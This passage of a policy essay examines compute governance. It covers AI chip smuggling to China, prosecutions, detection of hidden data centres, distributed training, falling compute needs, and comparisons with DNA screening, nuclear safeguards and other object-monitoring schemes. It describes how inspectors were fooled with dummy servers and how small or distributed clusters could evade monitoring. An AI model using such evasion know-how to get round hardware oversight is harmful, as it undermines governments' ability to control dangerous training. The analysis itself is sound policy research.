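Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price used earlier ($500,000 for 16 H100s), the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Some of the difference may have innocent causes, such as goods travelling through a third country.

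Individual shipping records reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth only $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so it would have missed shipments with false descriptions.

The smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. A registry could account for the other 97 per cent and still miss 660,000 H100-equivalents, which are enough for 20 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 290,000, is enough for nine. Barnett (2026) also argues in *The Closing Window* that a regime can track most of the world's chips and still miss enough for a large training run.

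ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply of compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. By that estimate, smuggled chips make up a little under a quarter of the total.

Nvidia has disputed that smuggling matters this much, saying that building big data centres with smuggled chips is neither technically nor economically feasible (Marketplace, 2025). Smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's support, and someone has to gather them from several sources. But a March 2026 letter from sponsors of the Chip Security Act, published by Senator Cotton's office, cites a Reuters report in which an American official said that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip despite the ban. The size of the alleged shipments also suggests that some buyers expected to use the chips in bulk.

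### What the prosecutions reveal

In the largest case, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October. The co-founder pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, while the other defendant was a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant. It says it has cooperated with American and Taiwanese officials, but Singapore's government complained in November that the company had given only limited help to the country's investigation, according to Mint's *What to know about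 Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

How much of the $2.5 billion reached China is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers there, though prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the total arrived.

The indictment also describes a failed inspection in December 2025, when a Commerce Department officer came to check servers that were supposedly in storage. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China and that the contractor helped to set up dummies in their place. CSET rates physical inspection as one of only two secure methods for verifying a chip's location, but this officer apparently saw the right number of boxes. Inspectors could prevent this kind of deception by powering up a sample of stored machines and having each chip sign a random number with its secret key, which a dummy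 could not do.

A Texas company with almost no assets bought or tried to buy $160 million worth of AI chips, using more than $50 million in transfers that prosecutors linked to China. The case led to the first conviction for diverting AI chips, according to the prosecutor quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that about $50 million worth of the chips reached China. In a separate scheme, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse put a fictitious brand's labels on Nvidia chips, and federal agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day.

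Singapore has charged five people over servers that suppliers allegedly sold on the basis of false statements. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the most recent defendant faces 41 charges over 917 servers. If each held eight GPUs, the servers would contain about 7,300 chips. ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the servers in an earlier case went to Malaysia and then to an unidentified third place.

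Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the most useful example for designers of a registry. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. A registry would have flagged the missing 50,000 automatically, but it could not have shown whether they were in China, in a warehouse or in a building that the survey missed. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China.

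Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into the company, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in late November 2026, The Standard's *Megaspeed* reports. Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections and has hired a law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

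These cases show how long detection can take. The $2.5 billion scheme allegedly began around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges. Officials had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary before the charges, so they were already suspicious by then. The Texas company began buying chips in October 2024. Agents stopped one of its shipments four months later and arrested its owner in May 2025. All of these periods are longer than a 90-day training run.

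Investigators also relied heavily on information about people. They followed bank transfers, worked undercover and compared what suspects said with what they shipped. The cases suggest that once chips disappear, officials have to look for the people who took them. They do not show that location checks would fail, because none of the chips had to report its location.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the Bureau of Industry and Security looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report on staff shortages at the bureau, which reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia as recently as 2024.

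A domestic inspectorate would face a similar problem if the threshold were low. If it had 20 inspectors who each visited 50 sites a year, they would need 10 to 30 years to visit the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

A hidden data centre still needs electricity, a building, chips and staff, and each of these can reveal it. The table's rough comparisons use the earlier rate of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, which excludes cooling and networking.

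| Chips | Run they could complete in 90 days | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 MW | 33,000 American homes |
| 3,200 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 MW | A large hospital |
| 320 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.4 MW | A large supermarket |
| 16 | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 0.02 MW | Three home car chargers |

A government looking for hidden sites in its own country can ask electricity companies which customers have a large and steady demand. This would identify a site with 32,000 chips fairly easily, though it would also flag many factories, and it would be almost useless for finding a site with 16 chips. A foreign government would not usually have access to customers' bills, so it would have to infer demand from visible equipment such as power lines and substations.

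Satellite images can show a large site under construction, and later its cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses such images and public permits to track the biggest known data centres. But the images don't show which chips are inside, and an existing building may not look any different from outside after a small cluster is installed.

Investigators can also start with the supply records of companies that sell chips, transformers or cooling equipment, and look for deliveries that declared sites don't account for. The Megaspeed discrepancy came to light this way. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so the method is least reliable for these chips, which regulators most want to find.

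Finally, any of the builders, electricians and engineers employed at a large site might report it or mention it to a friend. Barnett adds that fairly few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a secret programme might struggle to recruit several of them unnoticed. But only two or three people might know about a 16-chip cluster.

Barnett considers satellite images, power analysis and supply records a partial substitute for inspecting sensitive sites, but gives no odds of detection. Suppose, for illustration, that electricity data, images, supply records and informants each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a particular site in a year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one exposes the site within a year is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, but the chance during a 90-day run is only about 30 per cent.

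If the site takes 18 months to build and the same detection rates apply during construction, the chance of finding it before the run ends rises to about 92 per cent. Someone who puts chips in an existing building avoids most of this added risk. Treating the detection methods as independent also overstates the chance of detection, because a government that hides a site's electricity use can probably also intimidate its staff.

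Late detection is much less useful against forbidden training runs than against smuggling. Investigators who catch a smuggler after two years can still prevent the next shipment, but if they find a training run after it ends, the model may already be somewhere else. Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

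A state with no hidden chips may still have to convince a rival of that, even if it would rather not let anyone into its military data centres.

### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange data after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast links. Distributed training reduces this traffic. Groups of chips in different places each train their own copy of the model for a while, then combine the results. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, thought AI projects were probably easy to detect as long as frontier training needed many thousands of chips, but warned that this could change. Frontier companies and smaller groups have since published further improvements to distributed training.

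If spreading a training run across distant sites did not reduce efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 2,000 clusters of 16 chips for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 20 such clusters. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid both runs, but each cluster would be small enough to go undeclared, so inspectors would have no list of sites to visit.

Collecting 2,000 clusters without attracting attention would be hard for anyone except a government or a large company, but collecting 20 would be much easier. Distributed training therefore weakens low thresholds sooner than high ones.

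Barnett discusses several responses, including limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, as the MIRI draft proposes. This might be enough, because in the simplest forms of distributed training each site has to hold the whole model. As a rule of thumb, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes would allow models with up to about 80 billion weights. Some leading models are more than ten times larger. Developers could divide a larger model between sites, but the sites would then have to exchange far more data.

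A regulator could also lower the number of chips that people may own without declaring them, which would bring more small owners into the scheme. Or it could ask internet providers to look for traffic that resembles training. Barnett thinks a competent adversary might defeat this monitoring. The monitoring would also mean examining the connections of people who own no AI chips.

### How quickly compute needs fall

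Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. They measure the improvement by choosing a level of performance and comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach it. Published estimates of the annual fall in required compute range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to Barnett. The estimates probably vary so much because researchers study different abilities and disagree about which improvements to count.

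If a capability takes *N* chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes

*N* ÷ *r*ᵗ chips.

The table starts with the 32,000 chips that can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A 6-fold fall is a middle case chosen for illustration.

| Years from now | 3-fold fall per year | 6-fold fall per year | 60-fold fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
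| 1 | 10,700 | 5,300 | 530 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 890 | 9 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 | Less than 1 |
| 4 | 400 | 25 | Less than 1 |
| 5 | 130 | 4 | Less than 1 |

If the requirement falls 3-fold each year, it drops below 16 chips in just under seven years. If it falls 6-fold, this takes a little over four years, and if it falls 60-fold, less than two. At these three rates, a single home graphics card a tenth as fast as an AI chip would be enough after about 11½, 7 and 3 years.

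These dates could easily be wrong. They assume that progress continues at a constant rate, though easy improvements may run out or AI systems may speed up the research. Some methods save compute only in large runs, so small clusters might benefit less. A home graphics card may also have too little memory for a model it could otherwise train. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that chips stay the same, and newer ones will be faster.

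The table also holds capability fixed, while the most advanced developers keep using more compute. If training compute kept doubling every five and a half months, a frontier training run two years from now would use about 20 times as much compute as one today. If the compute needed to match a current model fell 3-fold each year, doing so would take about 3,600 chips by then.

Whether this is reassuring depends on what makes a model dangerous. Watching the largest clusters should remain useful if the danger is that one country gains a military advantage over another, because that depends on who has the best model. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon, however, remains dangerous after better models appear. Better models might help people improve the defences, but they would have to build them before the older capability spread.

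### Published weights and home computers

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, a few GPUs can be enough to run a frontier model. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable disk. They also fit within the memory limit that MIRI's draft sets for undeclared clusters, so someone could run a published copy without inspectors knowing the cluster existed.

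Home computers lag behind because a graphics card typically has 8 to 32 gigabytes of memory. But developers also publish smaller models, which are improving quickly. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that run on a single top-end gaming card matched the benchmark scores of the best models from less than a year earlier. Small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the true delay could be longer.

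A published model might also become dangerous if it uses more computation on each answer, as OpenAI's o1 does. But Barnett notes that if this took a very large amount of extra computation, only big clusters could provide it, and a regulator might already be monitoring those.

### The widening argument

Sceptics of compute monitoring argue that a regime that begins with a few big data centres cannot stay there. The argument has four steps.

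1. Monitoring hardware protects privacy as long as dangerous AI needs machines that individuals don't own.
2. The compute needed for any given capability keeps falling.
3. A regulator that keeps its threshold fixed will therefore miss more and more dangerous models, while one that lowers the threshold will have to monitor smaller machines.
4. The smallest machines are in people's homes, and monitoring those reveals what individuals are doing.

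On this view, object monitoring either stops working or turns into the kind of surveillance that Bostrom imagined. Supporters of monitoring accept much of this. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI who wants governments to be able to halt AI development, wrote in August 2026 that governing AI through compute will probably become infeasible at some point if efficiency keeps improving. He gave the example of someone being able to train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card.

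He identifies 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The table lists six of them and the additional monitoring each might require.

| Development | What a regulator might have to monitor | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Owners learn to fool the monitors on chips | Everything the chips run | Reversible |
| Too many existing chips escape tracking | Trade networks and sensitive sites | Difficult to reverse |
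| Distributed training improves | Smaller clusters and internet traffic | Difficult to reverse |
| Training becomes more efficient | Smaller clusters and AI researchers | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | The developer's inference and possible copying of the model | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Someone publishes such a model | Every cluster that could run it | Almost impossible to reverse |

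All but one of these would put more people or more private activity under observation. The exception is tracking lost chips, and even there the prosecutions suggest that investigators would soon examine bank accounts. Barnett also mentions the alternative of switching off chips whose monitors nobody trusts and letting rivals confirm that they are off. This would protect privacy very well, but the owners would lose everything the chips produce.

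### Can a regime avoid widening?

Barnett's main answer is to stop anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model. If no such model exists, nobody can run one on small hardware, and people can keep using existing models without inspection. This is plausible early on, because new capabilities have usually appeared first in expensive models. Regulators who watched only the largest clusters would have a reasonable chance of stopping the first dangerous run. But they would have to act before they knew exactly which run was dangerous, and the number of chips needed for such a run would keep falling.

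A lasting limit therefore also has to slow efficiency gains. Barnett thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on AI research. One way to enforce them is to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This would mean monitoring named people instead of home computers, but it would affect far fewer people. It would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

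Another option is to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offer them access through cloud companies, as Barnett suggests. A regulator would then have fewer places to inspect and would collect less information from small owners. But a university that now processes private data on its own 16 chips would have to send that data to a cloud company, whose records could link the work to its users.

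Barnett also wants new chips to carry tamper-resistant location devices that stay on permanently. A chip would not work if its location could not be verified. This goes further than the Chip Security Act and would create the kind of remote control that the act's opponents fear.

He argues for starting early because nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. Governments don't know how many untracked chips are too many, and they don't know what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He says the first measures, such as tracking chips and developing monitors, would cost relatively little, but he gives no estimate. The uncertainty also weakens his argument, because nobody can show that it isn't too late already, and a government could keep citing the unknown deadline to justify stronger measures.

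A less ambitious reply is that a temporary regime can still be worth having. If compute needs fall 3-fold a year, a limit based on large clusters might work for several years, during which governments could improve their defences against misuse and researchers could learn to make models safer. If they fall 60-fold a year, the limit might stop working soon after governments agreed on it. We can't tell from existing evidence which rate is closer to the truth, so the case for a temporary regime is much stronger for cheap measures that governments can introduce now than for special chips that won't be in wide use until the 2030s.

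According to the widening argument, regulators who insist on covering a fixed capability will need to monitor smaller machines as compute needs fall. That doesn't mean they will get the power to do so. A legislature could exempt every machine below a stated size and every private home, however little compute a dangerous model came to need. The regime would then lose coverage as efficiency improved, and the government would need a new law to extend monitoring into people's homes.

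## Machines and materials already monitored outside computing

Sceptics of compute monitoring expect it to spread from a few data centres to machines that ordinary people own. Governments and companies have monitored other objects for decades, which provides some evidence of how often monitoring spreads this way. International inspectors have kept accounts of nuclear material since the 1960s, and their work has hardly affected private individuals. American pharmacies began logging sales of certain cold medicines in 2006, and police can now search those logs by buyer's name.

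### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA matters most here, because screening it could stop someone from using AI to cause a pandemic. A laboratory orders DNA by sending a supplier a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the supplier builds the molecule and posts it. AI can increasingly help design these sequences. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. But someone still has to make the DNA to turn such a design into a virus. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI were among those who called for compulsory screening in a June 2026 open letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

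The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts how a Guardian reporter made the risk obvious in 2006 by ordering parts of the smallpox genome by mail. Many DNA suppliers now compare each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes this screening from a supplier's point of view and complains that companies that skip it can win orders that others refuse.

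Benchtop synthesisers make DNA synthesis harder to monitor because they print DNA inside the laboratory, so no outside supplier sees the order. They are also spreading. DNA Script, which makes one, has announced distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan.

### How SecureDNA compares sequences in secret

Checking an order against a central database creates two privacy problems. The order may be a trade secret, and the database would be a useful list for anyone looking for a dangerous virus. SecureDNA, a free screening system, tries to keep both secret. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works:

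1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping fragments and turns each one into a number.
2. It disguises the number with a random value and sends it to a set of key servers.
3. The key servers apply a secret key to the disguised number and send it back.
4. The software removes its own disguise. The key's effect remains.
5. The software sends the result to the database, which holds a list of hazards transformed with the same key. If the result is on the list, the fragment is hazardous.

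An example with small numbers shows why removing the disguise works. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose the fragment becomes the number 2, the supplier's random value is 3 and the secret key is 5.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier disguises the fragment | 2³ | 8 |
| Key servers apply the key | 8⁵ | 16 |
| Supplier removes the disguise | 16⁴ | 9 |
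| The same fragment with only the key | 2⁵ | 9 |

Raising to the power 4 undoes raising to the power 3 because 3 × 4 = 12, and the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic. The key servers received only the number 8 and the database only the number 9. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards from them.

Anyone who had the key could eventually decode the orders and the hazard list by trying every possible fragment. SecureDNA therefore splits the key into shares held by several servers, so that a thief would have to break into enough of them (three out of five, for example) before the system next changed the shares.

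The database's operator can see the length of each order and may be able to tell that two customers ordered some of the same fragments. The supplier still sees the whole sequence because it has to make the DNA. Privacy improves most with benchtop machines, because the order never has to leave the laboratory in readable form.

SecureDNA checks most orders without identifying the people behind them, but scientists who work with dangerous pathogens get less privacy. To obtain DNA that SecureDNA would otherwise refuse, a researcher must submit an exemption, which a biosafety officer has to approve. She then proves her identity with a physical security key or a one-time code, and each exempted order triggers a notice to the head of her laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers.

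### What tests of DNA screening have found

Baum and colleagues tested the system on orders for more than 150,000 pieces of DNA, 67 million letters in all, from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The system would have refused about 0.4 per cent, or roughly 600 pieces. Every refused sequence was closely related to a listed hazard, so the developers counted no random false alarms, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about one in 50,000.

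These were real orders, and presumably almost all came from legitimate researchers. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of a customer's intentions, and someone has to ask about them. The developers expect fewer than 100 first-time refusals a day worldwide, few enough for people to examine each one. A chip regulator facing 3,000 suspicious chips at a company that has trained nothing would be in a much worse position.

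*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) identifies structural flaws in SecureDNA's protocol. In October 2025, a study in Science reported that some sequences redesigned by AI could get past the screening software that suppliers use. According to Hindustan Times, these were computer tests, the researchers didn't show the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies shipped fixes before publication. In another study, a new algorithm that assesses an order as a whole caught every disguised sequence in its test data without a false alarm, according to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*.

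There seems to be no public case of screening stopping an attack, so nobody can say how well it deters one. Screening may also become less effective. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that gene-length screening is no longer enough by itself. They also say they would drop measures they have long championed if technology made them obsolete. Baum and colleagues expect protein-design software to gradually undermine their own system.

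### The American screening rules of 2026

The US government published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it in May 2025, and the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

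Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that a federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has verified
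- verify who their customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

A certified benchtop machine must also reject any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This rule resembles the operating licence that Foster wants for advanced GPUs, but the government has adopted it with much less controversy, perhaps because it applies only to new machines bought with federal money and because a rejected DNA order is easier to explain than a rejected computation.

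Critics mostly say the policy is too narrow. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped create SecureDNA, objects that the policy exempts short orders and privately funded buyers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it omits benchtop machines already in laboratories and does not require manufacturers to buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part.

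Congress could extend screening to all gene synthesis providers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require it, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), and the House has a similar bill. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers.

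The records are the main privacy risk. Eight years of orders would show what a laboratory was working on and when, and Monrad and colleagues want better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police. Baum and colleagues suggest a less revealing record, in which suppliers would keep only the encrypted fragments and trusted parties would release the keys after a catastrophe. Investigators could then trace the DNA without anyone having read the orders beforehand.

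### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for governing AI through hardware. Operators of nuclear plants report how much uranium and plutonium they hold, and inspectors from the IAEA check the figures. For each part of a plant, they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

If a storage site begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

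Nuclear material accounting works well for sealed containers, which inspectors can count. It is less precise in plants that dissolve spent fuel to extract plutonium, because measurement errors add up. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. In 2003 Japan disclosed a cumulative gap of 206 kg in the plutonium accounts of its Tokai plant. It later explained all but 59 kg, and nobody has shown that any went missing.

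Inspectors can't settle every question from the accounts, so they also put numbered seals on containers and install cameras in places such as fuel-storage pools. If a seal is intact and the footage shows no movement, they don't need to measure the material again. The cameras may record workers, but inspectors use them to watch fuel casks and hatches. The IAEA keeps the data confidential.

In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The measurement succeeded, but North Korea refused to open two further sites and eventually built nuclear weapons. In Iraq, inspectors regularly checked the declared material at the Tuwaitha complex during the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme located partly in other buildings on the same site.

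The failure in Iraq led to wider monitoring. Under the voluntary Additional Protocol of 1997, inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples, and governments must declare more of their nuclear research. Inspectors also turned to people once they suspected a state of cheating. In 2002 the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq let them interview its scientists in private, even abroad. This meant monitoring people, but only a small group of specialists. In over half a century, nuclear safeguards have not led to the surveillance of ordinary citizens. Safeguards do depend on the host country's cooperation. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

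Warheads are more secret than fuel stores, so inspectors would need an information barrier to examine a warhead. In one type, a computer inside a sealed box measures the warhead's radiation and shows only a green or red light, so the inspector has to trust the computer.

In 2014, researchers at Princeton proposed a way to check that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design, using detectors that count neutrons passing through it. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 450 to another. The owner secretly loads them beforehand with 700 and 550 counts. After the test both read 1,000, so the inspector learns that the warhead is genuine but nothing about its shape. A fake would produce a different total on at least one detector. To stop the owner from loading false numbers that suit a fake, the inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on the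 suspect warhead and which to use on one already known to be genuine.

The group has tried the method on arrangements of metal cubes. Researchers have worked on information barriers since the 1990s, but no treaty has yet used one to authenticate warheads. This precedent suggests that rival governments may be slow to adopt privacy-preserving checks on AI chips even after engineers have built them.

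### Colour printers that mark their pages

Many colour laser printers print a pattern of yellow dots, almost invisible to the naked eye, across each page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, decoded one manufacturer's pattern and found that it recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Manufacturers had added the dots to help governments catch banknote counterfeiters, without any public law or debate, and most owners did not know about them.

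Nobody collects printers' tracking dots centrally. To link a page to a buyer, someone who has the page must ask the manufacturer or a shop who bought the printer. This makes mass surveillance difficult, but the police can trace a pamphlet as easily as a forged banknote. Dutch police reportedly used the codes in 2004 to pursue a gang that forged railway tickets, a use beyond their original purpose. In 2008 the European Commission acknowledged that identifying people in this way might violate their right to privacy.

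The best-known case involving printer tracking dots is weaker evidence of their usefulness than people often assume. In 2017 The Intercept published a secret report about Russian hacking that Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. The published copy contained dots showing when it was printed. But according to the FBI, the NSA found her by checking its own records, which showed that six people had printed the report and that only she had emailed the news site from her work computer. Neither printer manufacturers nor the police seem to have published how many counterfeiters the dots have helped catch.

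### Logs of cold medicine and explosive ingredients

Some cold medicines contain pseudoephedrine, which illegal laboratories can turn into methamphetamine. Since 2006, American shops have had to keep these medicines behind the counter. Buyers show photo identification and sign a log with their name and address, and the shop keeps the record for at least two years. Federal law limits each buyer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day. Most states now use a shared electronic log, which blocks sales above the limit at any participating pharmacy and lets police look up individual buyers.

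The sales restrictions have had mixed results. Police found about 24,000 methamphetamine laboratories and dump sites in 2004 and only 7,000 in 2007, but about 15,000 in 2010, after producers had learned to work in small batches and to pay many people to buy the permitted amount each. The economists Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg estimated in 2014 that the restrictions reduced the number of laboratories by 36 per cent, but they found no clear fall in use of the drug. Imports from Mexico made up much of the lost supply. Having fewer home laboratories is still a benefit, because they often catch fire.

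The logs have also led police to people who only wanted to treat an illness. In 2009, police in Indiana arrested a grandmother who had exceeded the state's limit by buying two boxes of cold medicine for her family within a week.

The European Union's rules on explosive ingredients are meant to reach fewer people. They keep the riskiest chemicals from the general public, sometimes with exceptions for licence holders, and require sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Such reports can work, as when an American chemical supplier told the FBI in 2011 about a strange order from a student in Texas who was planning a bombing. But they help only if someone investigates them. Norway's security service received Anders Breivik's name through an international customs operation, because he had bought from a Polish chemical shop, and did not follow up before he killed 77 people in July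 2011.

### Proposals to stop 3D printers from making guns

3D printers build solid objects from layers of plastic, and hobbyists have used them to make gun parts without serial numbers. In 2023 a New York legislator proposed criminal background checks for people buying printers that could make such parts. Later proposals regulate the printer instead of its buyer. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring manufacturers to block the printing of guns, and a California bill introduced the next month would have restricted sales to models with approved detection software.

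Screening 3D printing jobs for gun parts resembles the screening of benchtop DNA machines, but gun parts are harder to recognise. Pathogens have known sequences, and many photocopiers block the copying of banknotes by detecting a special pattern that central banks print on them. Software has to recognise a gun part by its shape alone, and some brackets and tubes have similar shapes. If people printed a million objects a day, ten of them gun parts, and the software wrongly flagged one harmless object in a thousand, it would interrupt about 1,000 harmless jobs a day to catch at most ten gun parts.

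EFF opposes the proposals, arguing that determined users will get around the software, while everyone else may have to use the manufacturer's programs and perhaps send their designs to a remote server for checking. The remote check worries privacy advocates most because it would create a record of what people make at home. Nobody has measured whether blocking reduces gun crime.

### Why some schemes stayed narrow

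Two road camera systems are also useful cases because their technology is so similar. London installed cameras in 2003 to charge drivers for entering the city centre. In 2007 the government gave counter-terrorism police live access to them, and the mayor later allowed the police to use the data against ordinary crime. Germany began charging lorries for motorway use in 2005 with equipment that also records vehicles. But its toll law forbids any other use of the data, including by criminal investigators, and the interior minister tried and failed that year to open the system to them.

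| Scheme | Owners or buyers | In personal use? | Link to a named person | Who holds the data | Effect on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Governments and plant operators | No | None | Governments and the IAEA | Interviews with a few scientists |
| German lorry toll | Haulage firms | Rarely | Number plate | Toll operator | Little, as the law forbids other uses |
| DNA screening | Laboratories | Rarely | Customer checks | Suppliers, and the FBI for flagged orders | Records of professional buyers |
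| Printer dots | Millions of homes and offices | Yes | Purchase records, if any | No one centrally | Police can trace some documents |
| London road cameras | Millions of motorists | Yes | Number plate | Transport authority | Police can follow a car |
| Cold-medicine logs | Millions of patients | Yes | Photo identification | Pharmacies and a shared database | A searchable record of buyers |

Personal use seems to matter more than any other physical feature. The record of an object owned by a company mostly describes the company, while even a simple log from one owned by a patient or a motorist describes part of that person's life. The number of owners also matters, because a scheme with millions of them will include ordinary people.

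Identity documents turn a record of things into a record of people. A pharmacy that only counted boxes could enforce a limit per sale but not per person, so the government asked for names. Enforcing any limit on how much one person may own or use, such as the chip limits in MIRI's draft treaty, also requires names.

How easily data can be put to a new use depends on who holds them. Printer dots have revealed much less than they could because they are scattered over billions of pages, whereas a single policy change gave the police access to London's cameras. Germany's toll data are also held in one place, and every lorry has a number plate, but a clear legal ban kept that scheme narrow, at least when the minister first challenged it. Six cases are too few to prove which feature matters most, and Germany might have relaxed the ban if the toll had covered ordinary cars, because data on them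 would have been more useful to detectives.

### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

These cases suggest that monitoring 32,000 chips in a company's data centre would resemble nuclear safeguards much more than a pharmacy log. But an AI regulator's job would be harder than the IAEA's in several ways.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, and the IAEA has used its figure of 8 kg for decades. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, which could push a chip regulator towards monitoring home computers. Nuclear safeguards have never faced that pressure. Plutonium is also difficult to copy. A government that recovers a stolen kilogram has solved the problem, but recovering stolen chips achieves little if someone has already trained a model on them and sent it elsewhere.

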